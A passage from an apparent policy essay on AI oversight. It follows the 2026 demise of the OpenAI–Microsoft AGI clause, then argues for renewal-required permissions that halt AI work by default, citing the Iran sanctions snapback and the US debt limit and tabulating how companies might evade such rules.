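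The panel's role didn't last long. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process were unchanged, but on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. Willison concluded that the announcement had ended the AGI clause.

About four months later, OpenAI released Astra, and Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

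OpenAI said the new contract made the partnership simpler and more predictable, and no public evidence shows that the companies dropped the clause because AGI was close. Still, the companies could remove the panel's role just by agreeing to do so. If a contract creates a safety panel, at least one party to the contract should be someone who would lose if the panel were abolished.

### Stopping unless someone renews permission

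Outside judges still have to act under pressure, but reversing the default would let the rule take effect even if they did nothing. Work would stop when its permission expired unless someone outside the company renewed it. The chip licences described earlier would do this in hardware. At present the default is to proceed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that review before a model's release is voluntary in America and that Europe has no pre-release check.

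The UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme made the return of sanctions the default. If a party to the nuclear deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could normally veto sanctions, but here they could only veto keeping them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which weakened their effect.

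The same idea could help a frightened regulator. Suppose an official has a 10% chance of daring to halt a dangerous model. If the company instead needs the official's signature to continue, and pressure secures it 60% of the time, the work stops 40% of the time. If the company needs five signatures, and each official decides independently with the same odds, the work stops about 92% of the time.

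The main drawback is needless stops. If each of the five officials also has a 5% chance of refusing a safe project or missing the deadline, about 23% of safe projects will stop. Shorter permissions stop dangerous projects sooner but cause more mistaken stops. With weekly renewals, a project that becomes dangerous at a random moment runs for three or four days on average before its permission expires, compared with more than six weeks with quarterly renewals. But if each renewal has a 1% chance of failing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken stop a year is 41% with weekly renewals and about 4% with quarterly ones. Officials could also withhold renewal to punish a company they dislike, without having to justify an order.

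A company has several ways to defeat such a rule:

| How the company could keep working | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| It obtains a long permission before the danger appears | Cap the length of every permission |
| It moves the work to unlicensed chips, or gives it another name | Track chips, and define the covered work by computing power |
| It wins an emergency exemption from a court or legislature | Limit exemptions to a few days unless an outside body extends them |
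| It makes stopping so harmful that officials always renew | Require permission before customers depend on the model |

The last way is probably the hardest to prevent. The US Treasury has to stop borrowing at the legal debt limit unless Congress acts. Stopping could force the government to default, so Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit more than 75 times since 1960. An AI regulator would face similar pressure if hospitals and the armed forces already relied on the model. It could more easily refuse to renew permission for a training run, because nobody relies on an unfinished model yet.
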